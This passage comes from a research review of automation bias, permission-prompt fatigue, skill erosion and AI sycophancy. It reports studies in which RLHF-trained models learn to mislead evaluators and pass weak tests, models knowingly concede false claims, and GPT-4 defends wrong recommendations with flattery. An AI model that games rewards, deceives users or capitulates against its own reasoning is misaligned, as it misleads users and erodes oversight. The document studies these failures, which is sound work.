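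The third experiment tested whether people would be more careful if they had a reason to be. Half of the 450 participants could earn a 20-cent bonus for correct answers and found out immediately whether each answer was right. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, the bonus and feedback raised the share of faulty advice that people rejected from 20% to 42%. Greater suspicion of all the AI's advice could produce the same increase. But Shaw and Nave also report that the incentives helped more when the AI was accurate, so participants probably didn't reject much good advice.

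The experiment introduced the bonus and the feedback together, so it can't show which mattered. A later experiment suggests money has a limited effect. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people could consult a model that was usually wrong about the questions. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that their accuracy was 9%, or 16% if they were paid for accuracy, compared with 27% for people without AI. People without AI said they didn't know 44% of the time, compared with 3% for those with AI, or 8% if they were paid. Some people who would have answered correctly on their own asked the AI and got the question wrong.

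In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who trusted AI more followed more of its wrong answers. People with stronger reasoning ability and people who enjoy thinking hard followed fewer. Jones and colleagues likewise found that people who enjoy thinking hard were best at resisting persuasion. Reasoning ability and enjoyment of hard thinking are not measures of AI experience, and it isn't obvious that using a chatbot increases either.

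Shaw and Nave's results support the missed-error account's claim that people who trust AI more miss more errors, but their study didn't test whether experience increases trust. It also measured trust without manipulating it, so it's uncertain whether trust causes people to miss errors. Someone who is bad at these puzzles may trust an AI more for that reason.

Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), an account of the same research, warns that the risk is greatest when the people most eager to use AI are the least likely to question it. If those people become the heaviest users, heavy users will miss more errors even if using AI doesn't affect their judgement.

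Some studies have measured familiarity with AI more directly, and Puppart and Aru summarise two that found an advantage for people more familiar with AI. In a 2021 study by Jacobs and colleagues, clinicians who said they were "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times as likely as those who were "extremely familiar" with it to choose a treatment that matched the AI's recommendation. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) found that people who knew more about AI were less likely to rely on it too much or too little.

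Horowitz and Kahn's result is more useful for judging oversight because it also covers unwarranted rejections. But knowing how machine learning works is different from having used a chatbot for a year. Participants in both studies also already had their familiarity or knowledge before the study began. Clinicians who know about machine learning may differ from their colleagues in age, training or confidence, and any of these could explain why they follow the advice of machine learning systems less often.

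### Fatigue after many permission requests

Approval fatigue could affect even well-trained users. In August 2026, Anthropic published the results of the permission-prompt experiment mentioned earlier. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study, and they worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. They knew they would be evaluated, but not which behaviour would be measured.

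Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. The command never ran, whatever the tester decided. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the drop from 17% to 5% is between different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether the command's timing was random. If it appeared after a set time, for example, the testers who had already answered 50 requests would be the fastest clickers, and they may have been careless from the start. If the timing was random, fatigue or habit is a much better explanation.

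It is also unclear whether testers became worse at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones (their sensitivity) or just refused less of everything. Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the harmless commands in the test, but users reject about 3% of permission requests in normal use. If testers refused 3% of harmless commands at first and 0.5% after 50 requests, their sensitivity would have stayed at about 0.9, and only their willingness to refuse would have changed. If they refused 3% throughout, their sensitivity would have dropped from about 0.9 to 0.2.

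Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Some of these rejections are probably changes of mind, but the contrast with how users treat commands suggests that people who approve commands with little scrutiny haven't necessarily stopped supervising the agent. Plans are also easier to understand than commands and far less frequent.

The low refusal rate may not carry over to real work. The testers had no files of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful, but knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the experiment to support its decision to stop asking most users for permission by default.

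These results don't show what happens as people gain experience over months, because someone can answer 50 permission requests in one long session and Anthropic doesn't report how long the testers had used coding agents before the study. If attention recovers overnight, long-standing users should refuse dangerous commands about as often as newcomers at the same point in a session. If the habit of clicking "yes" carries over between days, they should refuse them less often from the start of each session.

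The code reviewers in Yu and colleagues' study approved more of the agents' changes over several months. They may have formed a lasting habit of approving changes, but the code may also have improved. Researchers could avoid this ambiguity by planting a dangerous command, which would be just as dangerous however much the agent had improved. They would need to show it to both new and long-standing users at a random point in the session, and record how many harmless commands each group refuses.

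## Experiments on whether subject knowledge helps people catch AI errors

Some of the users who looked fluent in the WildChat transcripts may simply have known their subject. Researchers can test how much subject knowledge matters by giving the same wrong advice to people with different amounts of it. Radiology suits these experiments because most scans have a right answer and radiologists differ widely in experience.

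### Radiologists and false findings

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the first ten suggestions were all correct so that the radiologists would find the system credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

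In a smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. They read each scan once with AI and once without, and some of the AI's findings were false. In one scan, the AI marked an infundibulum, a harmless widening where a small artery branches off. Someone who doesn't know the difference can easily mistake it for an aneurysm.

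The table shows how often radiologists rated mammograms correctly and how often readers rated a brain scan as unremarkable when the AI's finding was false.

| Reader's experience | Mammograms: correct suggestion | Mammograms: wrong suggestion | Brain scans: without AI | Brain scans: with a false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
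| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

When the AI's suggestion was correct, the three groups of radiologists were within 3 percentage points of each other in accuracy. When it was wrong, the very experienced group was right more than twice as often as the inexperienced group. Testing radiologists only on cases the AI got right would therefore hide most of the difference in skill.

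Even so, the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Their accuracy was lower than when the suggestion was correct, so they weren't ignoring the AI. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how they would have done alone. Part of the drop may come from losing the help of a correct suggestion rather than from being misled by a wrong one.

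The aneurysm experiment does include unaided readings, and the very experienced readers did just as well with a false AI finding as without AI. But each group contributed only 30 readings of these scans, from three people reading ten scans each, so one unusually stubborn reader could change the result. Unchanged ratings could also mean that these readers ignored the AI, in which case they would not have benefited from its correct findings either.

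Experience may also have protected people better here because the AI marked a particular spot. A reader who knows what an infundibulum looks like can examine that spot and dismiss the finding. A BI-RADS suggestion sums up a whole mammogram without showing the reader where to look.

Neither experiment fully isolates the effect of knowledge. Long practice also brings seniority and confidence, which may make radiologists more willing to overrule an AI.

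### Knowledge that people don't use

People can also have the relevant knowledge but fail to use it after seeing an AI's assessment. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods tested 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses with a method they call Joint Activity Testing. The method measures how people and an AI system perform together when the AI does well, badly and in between, because an average can hide rare but severe failures.

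In the experiment described in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), each participant reviewed ten patient cases and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. They always saw the patient's vital signs and lab results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the AI's estimate of how likely an emergency was, its annotations of the relevant data, both, or neither.

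Morey, Rayo and Woods report in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) that participants did 53–67% better than without AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96–120% worse when they were most misleading. The percentages are changes in how well participants distinguished emergencies from other patients. For example, if participants without AI rated emergencies three points higher than other patients, a 100% loss would mean that they rated both the same, and a 120% loss would mean that they rated emergencies 0.6 points lower.

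Participants working without AI had easily handled some of the cases the algorithm got wrong, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain this collapse. The annotations made little difference, even when the data they highlighted didn't support the prediction. Morey and colleagues think the prediction changed how participants assessed the patient. They don't think participants were lazy or had consciously left the decision to the AI.

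The three researchers also write that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicts who will recover from an AI's mistakes. But their nursing study is weak evidence about experience, since it had only 12 licensed nurses and most of the students were undergraduates. The university's account gives no separate result for the licensed nurses, though it says the analysis allowed for differences in clinical experience. The radiology experiments tested far fewer people but compared a wider range of experience.

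Doctors who classify a case correctly may still follow a wrong AI estimate when deciding on care. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested residents (doctors training in a specialty) on breast imaging cases where the AI's risk estimate was wrong. In 19.4% of the cases that residents had put in the correct BI-RADS category, they still followed the AI's estimate when deciding what to do for the patient. They chose the wrong category but made the right decision in only 4.3% of evaluations.

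Some of this may be caution, since a resident might order an extra test because the AI's estimate was high. But a quiz on reading mammograms would not have revealed the problem, because these residents had read the images correctly. Physicians with 20 hours of AI training also lost accuracy when ChatGPT's recommendations contained errors, so even medical knowledge and AI training together don't guarantee that people will catch AI errors.

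### Programmers who finish without understanding

A study of programming students provided some early evidence that lessons about AI don't make up for missing subject knowledge. In *The Widening Gap*, Prather, Reeves and colleagues (2024) watched 21 students from an introductory course write a short C++ program that checks whether a list has more positive or more negative numbers. The students could use ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the user types. Their professor had used both tools in class and had often discussed misleading or wrong answers.

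All but one of the students finished a working program within the 35-minute limit, but eye tracking and the students' spoken thoughts revealed large differences in how they worked. Some students used the AI to write code they already had in mind, and ignored suggestions that were wrong or unhelpful. Others struggled to judge their own progress, and the AI sometimes made this worse. These students often thought they had done better than they had, which Prather and colleagues call an "illusion of competence".

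Students with lower grades tended to have more of the difficulties that the AI had introduced, with a correlation of −0.50. All the students had attended the same course, so access to lessons about AI can't explain why some struggled more than others. The lessons may still have helped everyone a little, but the study had no comparison group without them to test this. The study was also small, and the tools of the time mostly suggested code that the student then accepted or rejected.

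In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 54 computer science students either an agent that edited their code directly or a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. Each student took a quiz on web programming, then built a variant of tic-tac-toe. Afterwards, they answered unannounced questions about their own code and could see only the snippets included in the questions.

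Among students who used the chatbot, those with higher scores on the initial quiz built more accurate games. Quiz scores made no clear difference to the games built with the agent, because nearly all of those games were good. In both groups, students with higher quiz scores understood their code better, but agent users overall understood theirs much less than chatbot users did.

The agent therefore hid differences in knowledge, much as correct suggestions did for the radiologists. The students' finished games didn't show which of them could explain the code.

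Knowledge was less useful in the last part of the experiment, when students had to add features without the agent. Higher quiz scores predicted better results for students who had used the chatbot throughout, but not for those who had started with the agent. Balepur and colleagues suggest that experts and novices may struggle about equally to extend code that an agent wrote for them. The statistical model explained very little of the variation in these results, so the finding is tentative.

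Understanding code also isn't the same as catching errors in it. The participants were all students, and they couldn't reread the code during the questions. A reviewer at work can reread it, and may read more carefully if someone's data depends on it. The closest evidence from everyday use is Anthropic's comparison of Claude Code sessions, in which people who seemed to know the task recovered from trouble more often than novices.

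### Persuasive errors and too little time

The wrong advice in the mammography experiment consisted of ratings without explanations. A language model can also produce arguments for its wrong answers, and its training may make those arguments more persuasive. Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and developers train a second model to predict those ratings, then train the first model to produce outputs that score well. If raters approve of wrong answers that sound right, the model can raise its score by making its answers more convincing, even when they are wrong.

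In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with two small language models. In a reading task, 35 people had three minutes to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage, given a model's argument for one of them. In a programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it.

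For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two sources of feedback: people's judgements of similar arguments, and ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare the answers of two models. The table shows how people's judgements changed after the training.

| Task | Wrong outputs approved, before → after | All judgements that were wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, feedback on similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
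| Reading, Chatbot Arena feedback | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models barely got better at the tasks themselves. An error rate of 58.5% is higher than the 50% people would have averaged by tossing a coin.

Lower effort doesn't explain the change. People used their full three minutes on the reading task before and after the model's training. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests. This is a problem for the pushback account, which relies on engaged users finding more errors, because these users were just as engaged but found fewer.

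The trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that a student had written, while the untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. The trained model also wrote more tangled code, and students who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on the same tests that its wrong programs could pass.

These judges lacked time at least as much as knowledge. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. The dataset's correct answers came from small groups of people who had no time limit. The students knew Python. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare judges of different ability, so the experiment can't show how much protection greater expertise would have given.

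The programming result also depends on an unusual reward. Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings of programs, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each program. It is not very surprising that the model learned to pass simple tests. They defend this choice by showing that the reward correlated with people's judgements at 0.59, nearly as well as those judgements correlated with one another (0.63).

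In a separate run, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct. These models became more accurate and, when they were wrong, misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from the flawed reward, not from reinforcement learning itself. Developers can measure correctness for much code and mathematics, but rarely for legal advice or a business plan.

Both models had about seven billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, so the size of the effect may differ in larger models. The point about readable code has some later support. Balepur and colleagues, whose agent ran on GPT-4.1, found that students understood their programs better when the agent had written simpler code.

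### Whether AI use wears down the knowledge needed to check it

If subject knowledge helps people catch AI errors, even somewhat, it matters whether using AI reduces that knowledge. Bainbridge had the same worry about automation in industrial plants. The evidence on AI now includes a small randomised trial of programmers and an observational study of doctors.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 software developers two tasks that required Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Most had at least seven years of coding experience, but Trio was new to them. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the full solution. All the developers had up to 35 minutes, were told to work as fast as possible, and then took a 14-question quiz on Trio without AI.

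Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports in its summary of the trial that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which tested whether people could find and diagnose errors in code. People would need this skill to notice that an AI's code was wrong. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

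Shen and Tamkin attribute the other group's higher scores to the practice its members got from running into errors and having to fix them on their own. People don't get that practice when an assistant writes working code for them.

Results within the AI group varied a lot with how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched every screen recording and identified six patterns of use. In the three where people stayed mentally engaged, for instance by asking for explanations or only asking conceptual questions, quiz scores averaged 65–86%. In the other three, they averaged 24–39%. People who kept going back to the AI to debug their code had the lowest average score and were also the slowest, at 31 minutes.

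Those debugging conversations might well look fluent in a chat log, because the user reports problems and refines the work over many turns, yet these users learned the least. However, the 26 people were divided among six patterns, which leaves about four in each. Nobody assigned them to a pattern, so some developers may have asked the AI for one fix after another because they were already struggling.

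The main comparison is stronger because Shen and Tamkin randomised it, but with 52 people, the true effect could be anything from small to very large. By chance, six people in the group without AI had a perfect score on an earlier test of related concepts, compared with three in the AI group, although the AI group was faster on the warm-up task. Most importantly, the trial measured what people learned about a new library in about half an hour. It doesn't show that developers lose skills they already have, or that the AI group wouldn't have caught up after a month of using Trio.

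Other evidence on learning is mixed. *Repair as Representational Work* (2026) cites a study of 69 learners aged 10 to 17 in which a code generator did not harm learning. Most of the junior developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) said that they learned less deeply with AI. In 12 of the 13 interviews, developers said they no longer took questions about syntax or implementation to senior colleagues, so those colleagues have fewer chances to notice misunderstandings.

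Developers surveyed for *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) reported that when they program with AI, they read less documentation, step through code with a debugger less often, and more often lose track of what their code is supposed to do. They reported finding and fixing bugs about as much as before, but if their answers are accurate, they get less practice at tracing the causes.

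A loss of this kind might appear first in people who learned their trade with AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of elite skill formation, found that newer cohorts practised in a style consistent with AI use, and that the shift did not come from established users adopting it. The study's tests don't establish that AI caused the difference.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

In a 2025 paper, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied doctors who had acquired their skill long before AI arrived. Four endoscopy centres in Poland introduced an AI system that points out growths in the colon during a colonoscopy, and doctors then performed some colonoscopies with the AI and some without. The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with those performed without it in the three months after.

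*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews the results. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) amounts to about 39 patients in the later group.

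The study is observational, so something else may have changed when AI was introduced. The later group had more men (45%, up from 38%), but that should have raised the detection rate, because men were much more likely to have adenomas. The odds of finding an adenoma were about 27% lower after AI was introduced, and 31% lower once the researchers adjusted for such differences between the patients.

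A heavier workload is a more serious alternative explanation. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI. Busier doctors may have hurried. Zhou notes that the study doesn't report withdrawal time (how long the doctor inspects the colon while removing the scope), which could have a large effect on detection. She also says it is unclear whether all the later patients examined without AI were randomly assigned to that group.

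Detection fell at all four centres, but by very different amounts, according to The Hospitalist. The average number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 and 0.063). Doctors found cancer in six patients before and eight after, although these numbers are too small to rule out harm.

If AI did cause the drop, the doctors may have got used to a system that drew their attention to growths, and searched less actively without it. Zhou mentions an experiment with colonoscopy videos in which people's eyes moved less when AI was marking growths. Doctors with decades of experience are unlikely to have forgotten what an adenoma looks like within three months. A lapse in attention might disappear after a few weeks without AI, or with a reminder to search the whole image, whereas lost knowledge would require retraining.

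Patients may still be better off with AI. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials like these could exaggerate the benefit if exposure to AI had made doctors worse at the unaided colonoscopies used for comparison. Zhou thinks this is hard to support without knowing which doctors in each trial had used AI before.

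### Fluent users outside their own field

AI makes it much easier to work in an unfamiliar field, so people who are skilled with AI often use it on subjects they know little about. One developer interviewed for *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) used AI to build a project with unfamiliar technologies. The developer could check that the project behaved as intended but couldn't check the underlying code.

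Checking how a program behaves can be enough for a small tool with one user, who will probably run into any fault that matters. It is much less reassuring for software that stores other people's data. The students in Wen and colleagues' programming task also judged programs by their behaviour when they couldn't follow the code, and they approved nearly half of the wrong programs. They knew the language, so they had a better idea of what to test than a newcomer would.

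Most developers seem aware of the problem. Of the 20 interviewed, 19 said they build some understanding before they hand unfamiliar work to an AI. But 15 did so by asking an AI to explain it, and only six by consulting documentation or other references. Shen and Tamkin's results suggest that asking for explanations is a good way to learn, but it is unlikely to help developers catch a mistake if the AI's explanation contains the same misconception as the code it later writes.

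*ChatGPT* (2026), a study of people changing a program they hadn't written, tentatively concludes that AI lets people with a medium level of understanding complete tasks that similar people fail without it. They still may not be able to judge the result as well as an expert, and a finished task may hide the difference, as it did for the students who built games with an agent.

Outside their own field, fluent users can check facts in a reference work or ask a colleague who knows the subject. The colleague doesn't need to be good with AI, but should preferably form an opinion before seeing the AI's answer. The nursing participants could often recognise an emergency until a misleading prediction appeared next to the patient's data.

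## What happens after a user pushes back

An objection helps the user only if the AI responds well to it, and the right response depends on whether the original answer was wrong.

### Four ways an objection can end

| | The AI gives way | The AI holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Its answer was wrong** | Helps the user, if the new answer is right | The error stays, and the user may now believe it |
| **Its answer was right** | The user loses a correct answer | Helps the user, who was mistaken |

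Researchers call a model sycophantic when it gives way to please the user. According to *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), the benchmark SycEval divides sycophancy into "regressive", when the model changes a right answer to a wrong one, and "progressive", when it changes a wrong answer to a right one. The opposite fault is stubbornness, which *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) defines as keeping the original answer when the information supplied supports a different one.

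Many tests cover only one row of the table. If the simulated user is always mistaken, a model that never changes its answer gets a perfect score, although it would be useless to someone who had found a real error. SycoBench-600 is an exception because it measures both how often a model gives in and how selectively it accepts corrections, according to *FIGS* (2026).

### Right answers that don't survive a challenge

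In an early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked five AI assistants questions from five datasets, including maths problems and trivia, and replied to each answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" In one exchange, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer in 2020, then apologised and switched to India. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Assistants sometimes abandoned correct answers even after saying they were highly confident.

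*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reports that in FlipFlop, a similar experiment with ten models and seven tasks, models reversed 46% of their answers when asked "are you sure?" *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by an average of 17%. If that means 17 percentage points, at least 17 of every 100 answers went from right to wrong, and at most about 15 went from wrong to right.

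These models are old, but *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in four recent commercial models. A language model played a user who held a false belief, never conceded, and made a new argument in every message. Each conversation ended when the tested model stated the false belief as its own view, or after 25 turns. Half of the 200 opening questions contained a factual error, and the other half assumed a stereotype was true.

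Tang and colleagues count a model as having collapsed at the first turn if it didn't give the correct position there. The table leaves those cases out, so it shows only how often models gave up a position they had stated.

| Model | Factual error: gave way within 5 turns | Factual error: within 25 turns | Stereotype: within 5 turns | Stereotype: within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
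| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 46% | 91% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 73% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 23% | 64% | 0% | 20% |

Few people would argue a factual point with a chatbot for 24 rounds. The five-turn results, which allow up to four objections, are more relevant to ordinary use, and they are still high for factual errors. Claude Sonnet 5 also served as the judge, which may have biased its own results, but a human annotator agreed with its verdicts on 88% of 100 sampled turns.

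The traffic-light conversation comes from the test itself. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, then agreed after 11 challenges that they detect weight. Its reasoning trace, the text that some models generate before replying, described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply contained none. In the collapses that Tang and colleagues analysed where they could read such traces, 50–89% of the traces still contained the correct position.

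A changed answer therefore doesn't prove that the user was right. This is a problem for the idea that practice teaches people where AI goes wrong. Someone who objects to a correct answer and gets an apology will probably remember catching an error. After enough of these exchanges, a user could become very confident about spotting errors without getting any better at it.

When a user talks a chatbot out of a correct answer, a model annotating the transcript could label the exchange a visible failure, because a correction followed by an apology looks like one. The assistants Sharma and colleagues tested included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which WildChat also used, so some of the visible failures in WildChat may have been exchanges of this kind.

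Language models' tendency to drop an answer when a user objects seems to come largely from the training that turns them into assistants. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Base models, which haven't had that training, mostly kept their answers when the user objected, but every later version sometimes dropped them. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of the later versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

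Human ratings are one likely reason models give in when users push back. Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of responses that people had compared, and found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which one they preferred. People also preferred truthful responses, other things being equal.

### Objections that don't fix anything

Although models give way easily, Tran (2026) found in *Not One Belief* that how easily a user can correct a wrong answer depends on whether the user supplies the right one. The experiments separate what a user does, such as asking again or saying that the answer is wrong, from any replacement answer in the message.

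Replying only "I think that's wrong" made correct answers less stable but fixed almost no wrong ones. Tran also tested 81 trivia questions that the open model Qwen2.5-7B had answered incorrectly twice. Asking again several times corrected two of the answers, and starting a new chat corrected none. Telling the model the correct answer corrected 75–95%, depending on the wording.

Letting the model decline to answer didn't help much either. It declined 94% of the questions it had kept getting wrong, but also 62% of those it had kept getting right.

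A user who can state the correct answer hardly needs the AI to supply it, but AI fluency may still help a user who can't, because that user can look for a source. When Tran gave models one retrieved sentence that contained the answer, they corrected 67–76% of their persistent errors. A sentence without the answer corrected at most 12% of those errors, and in some tests it made models abandon up to 70% of their correct answers. Pasting in a source therefore helps mainly if it contains the answer, and a user new to the subject may struggle to tell whether it does.

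Tran tested fairly small open models on questions with short answers, and the persistent errors were selected for being stubborn. In longer work, objections often contain useful information even if they don't contain the solution. For example, a programmer's report that a function crashes when the list is empty tells the AI where to look, unlike "that's wrong."

### Wrong answers that the AI defends

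Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues describe the opposite problem in *GenAI as a Power Persuader*. They logged how consultants at Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The study covered 72 consultants and 4,339 prompts, according to Walsh's MIT Sloan article *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*.

When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 first produced more statistics to support it. If they persisted, its replies included apologies, flattery and promises of more effort, but the conclusion stayed the same. Further questions led to a wider mix of logical arguments, claims about its own credibility and attempts to build rapport. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing" and report that it intensified as the consultants pushed harder.

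How to interpret GPT-4's replies depends on what counted as a challenge. Keith Ferrazzi's *AI doesn’t just make mistakes. It defends them* lists fact-checking, exposing flaws and pushing back, but Walsh also mentions requests for clarification or justification. A request to justify a recommendation invites arguments for it, so a reply that gives them isn't a sign that GPT-4 resists correction. It would be more worrying if GPT-4 kept a recommendation after a consultant had shown that it was based on a wrong figure.

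The sample size is also unclear. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, puts it at 244 consultants. The 72 may be those who tried to check GPT-4's work, which would be fewer than a third of the sample. Walsh doesn't report how many consultants GPT-4 persuaded or how often it changed its recommendation.

Stephen Downes points out on his website that the study used a single model from 2023. He also doubts that the task had a correct answer, and without one, nobody can tell whether GPT-4 should have changed its recommendation when challenged. According to a summary on stateofai.pages.dev, the researchers deliberately chose a task beyond GPT-4's abilities. That would make a poor recommendation likely, but it wouldn't establish that each challenged recommendation was wrong.

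GPT-4 gave up a correct fact about rice but defended a business recommendation, which may be because the two tasks give a model different ways to be agreeable. With a one-word answer, a model can do little except keep it or replace it. In a long analysis, it can concede a detail, thank the user for noticing and leave the conclusion unchanged, which can feel to the user like winning the argument. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* criticises tests that record only whether a model changed its answer, because they don't distinguish a model that holds firm while apologising from one that argues back.

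*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) provides newer evidence of stubbornness. It compares how often models adopt the same suggestion when it comes from the user and when it comes from a source described as reliable.

| Model | Adopted the user's suggestion | Adopted the reliable source's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |

The first column alone is not enough to compare the models, although Opus 5 looks much better on it. In half of the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the user's suggestion was right. If the suggestions in the other half were all wrong, an ideal model would have adopted 50% of all suggestions. Opus 5 must then have rejected at least 58% of the correct suggestions, and Sonnet 5 must have accepted at least 56% of the wrong ones. Each model does well on one row of the four-case table and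 badly on the other.

Among the models tested, those more likely to follow the user were also more likely to follow a reliable source. Training a model not to give in to users may therefore also make it harder to correct, a risk that *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) describes. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) instead proposes having an agent write down its claims, evidence and confidence before it reads the user's reaction. The agent can then compare the objection with a record that the objection hasn't influenced.

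### Early mistakes that persist

The repeating loops and partial recoveries in WildChat suggest that models also have trouble recovering from mistakes over a long conversation. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested this in more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models. They split complete instructions for tasks, such as writing code or solving a maths problem, into pieces that a simulated user revealed one at a time.

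For example, the user might first ask how long until Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages explain that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that two melt every 15 minutes and that he wants 60. A model that answers after the first message has to guess all of this.

Laban and colleagues found that models performed 39% worse on average when an instruction was split across several messages than when they got it all at the start. Models kept about 95% of their original performance when they received all the pieces together in one message, so the rewording explains little of the drop. Their best attempts got only moderately worse when the instruction was split, but the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled. Models tended to propose a full solution too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely too much on that first attempt after the user supplied the missing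 details.

The simulated users added information but never told the model that it was wrong, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would have recovered if a user had objected. It also used models from 2025 and earlier. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the drop in performance comes from a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, not from a lack of ability. The paper reports a method that reduces the drop significantly, which suggests that the problem isn't permanent.

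Users can also help by restating all their requirements. When the simulated user did this in a final message, GPT-4o's average score on four tasks rose from 59 to 77, about halfway back to the 93 it scored with complete instructions. Putting everything into one message in a new chat should work even better, because the model would have no earlier attempt to build on.

However, a new chat didn't correct any of Tran's 81 trivia errors. Starting again helps when the AI has misunderstood the request, but not when it gets a fact wrong every time.

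### Frequent objections and informative ones

Suppose two users each get 100 answers from an AI, 20 of them wrong. The first objects to a random 30% of the answers. The second objects to 70% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. These numbers are invented.

The random user makes 30 objections, 6 to wrong answers and 24 to right ones. The selective user makes only 18, of which 14 are to wrong answers and 4 to right ones. The value of an objection as evidence depends on the ratio of the hit rate $H$ to the false-alarm rate $F$:

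$$\frac{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{objection})}{P(\text{right} \mid \text{objection})} = \frac{20}{80} \times \frac{H}{F}$$

For the random user, $H/F$ is 1. An answer this user objects to has a 20% chance of being wrong, the same as any other answer, so the 30 objections don't help locate the errors. For the selective user, $H/F$ is 14, so a disputed answer has a 78% chance of being wrong. Only 7% of the answers this user doesn't dispute are wrong.

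How many errors remain depends on the AI as well. Let $W$ and $R$ be the numbers of objections to wrong and right answers, $c$ the chance that an objection corrects a wrong answer, and $b$ the chance that it breaks a right one. Then

$$\text{errors left} = 20 - Wc + Rb$$

| How the AI responds to objections | Corrects wrong answers ($c$) | Breaks right answers ($b$) | Errors left, random user | Errors left, selective user |
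|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives way, and finds the right answer if it was wrong | 100% | 100% | 38 | 10 |
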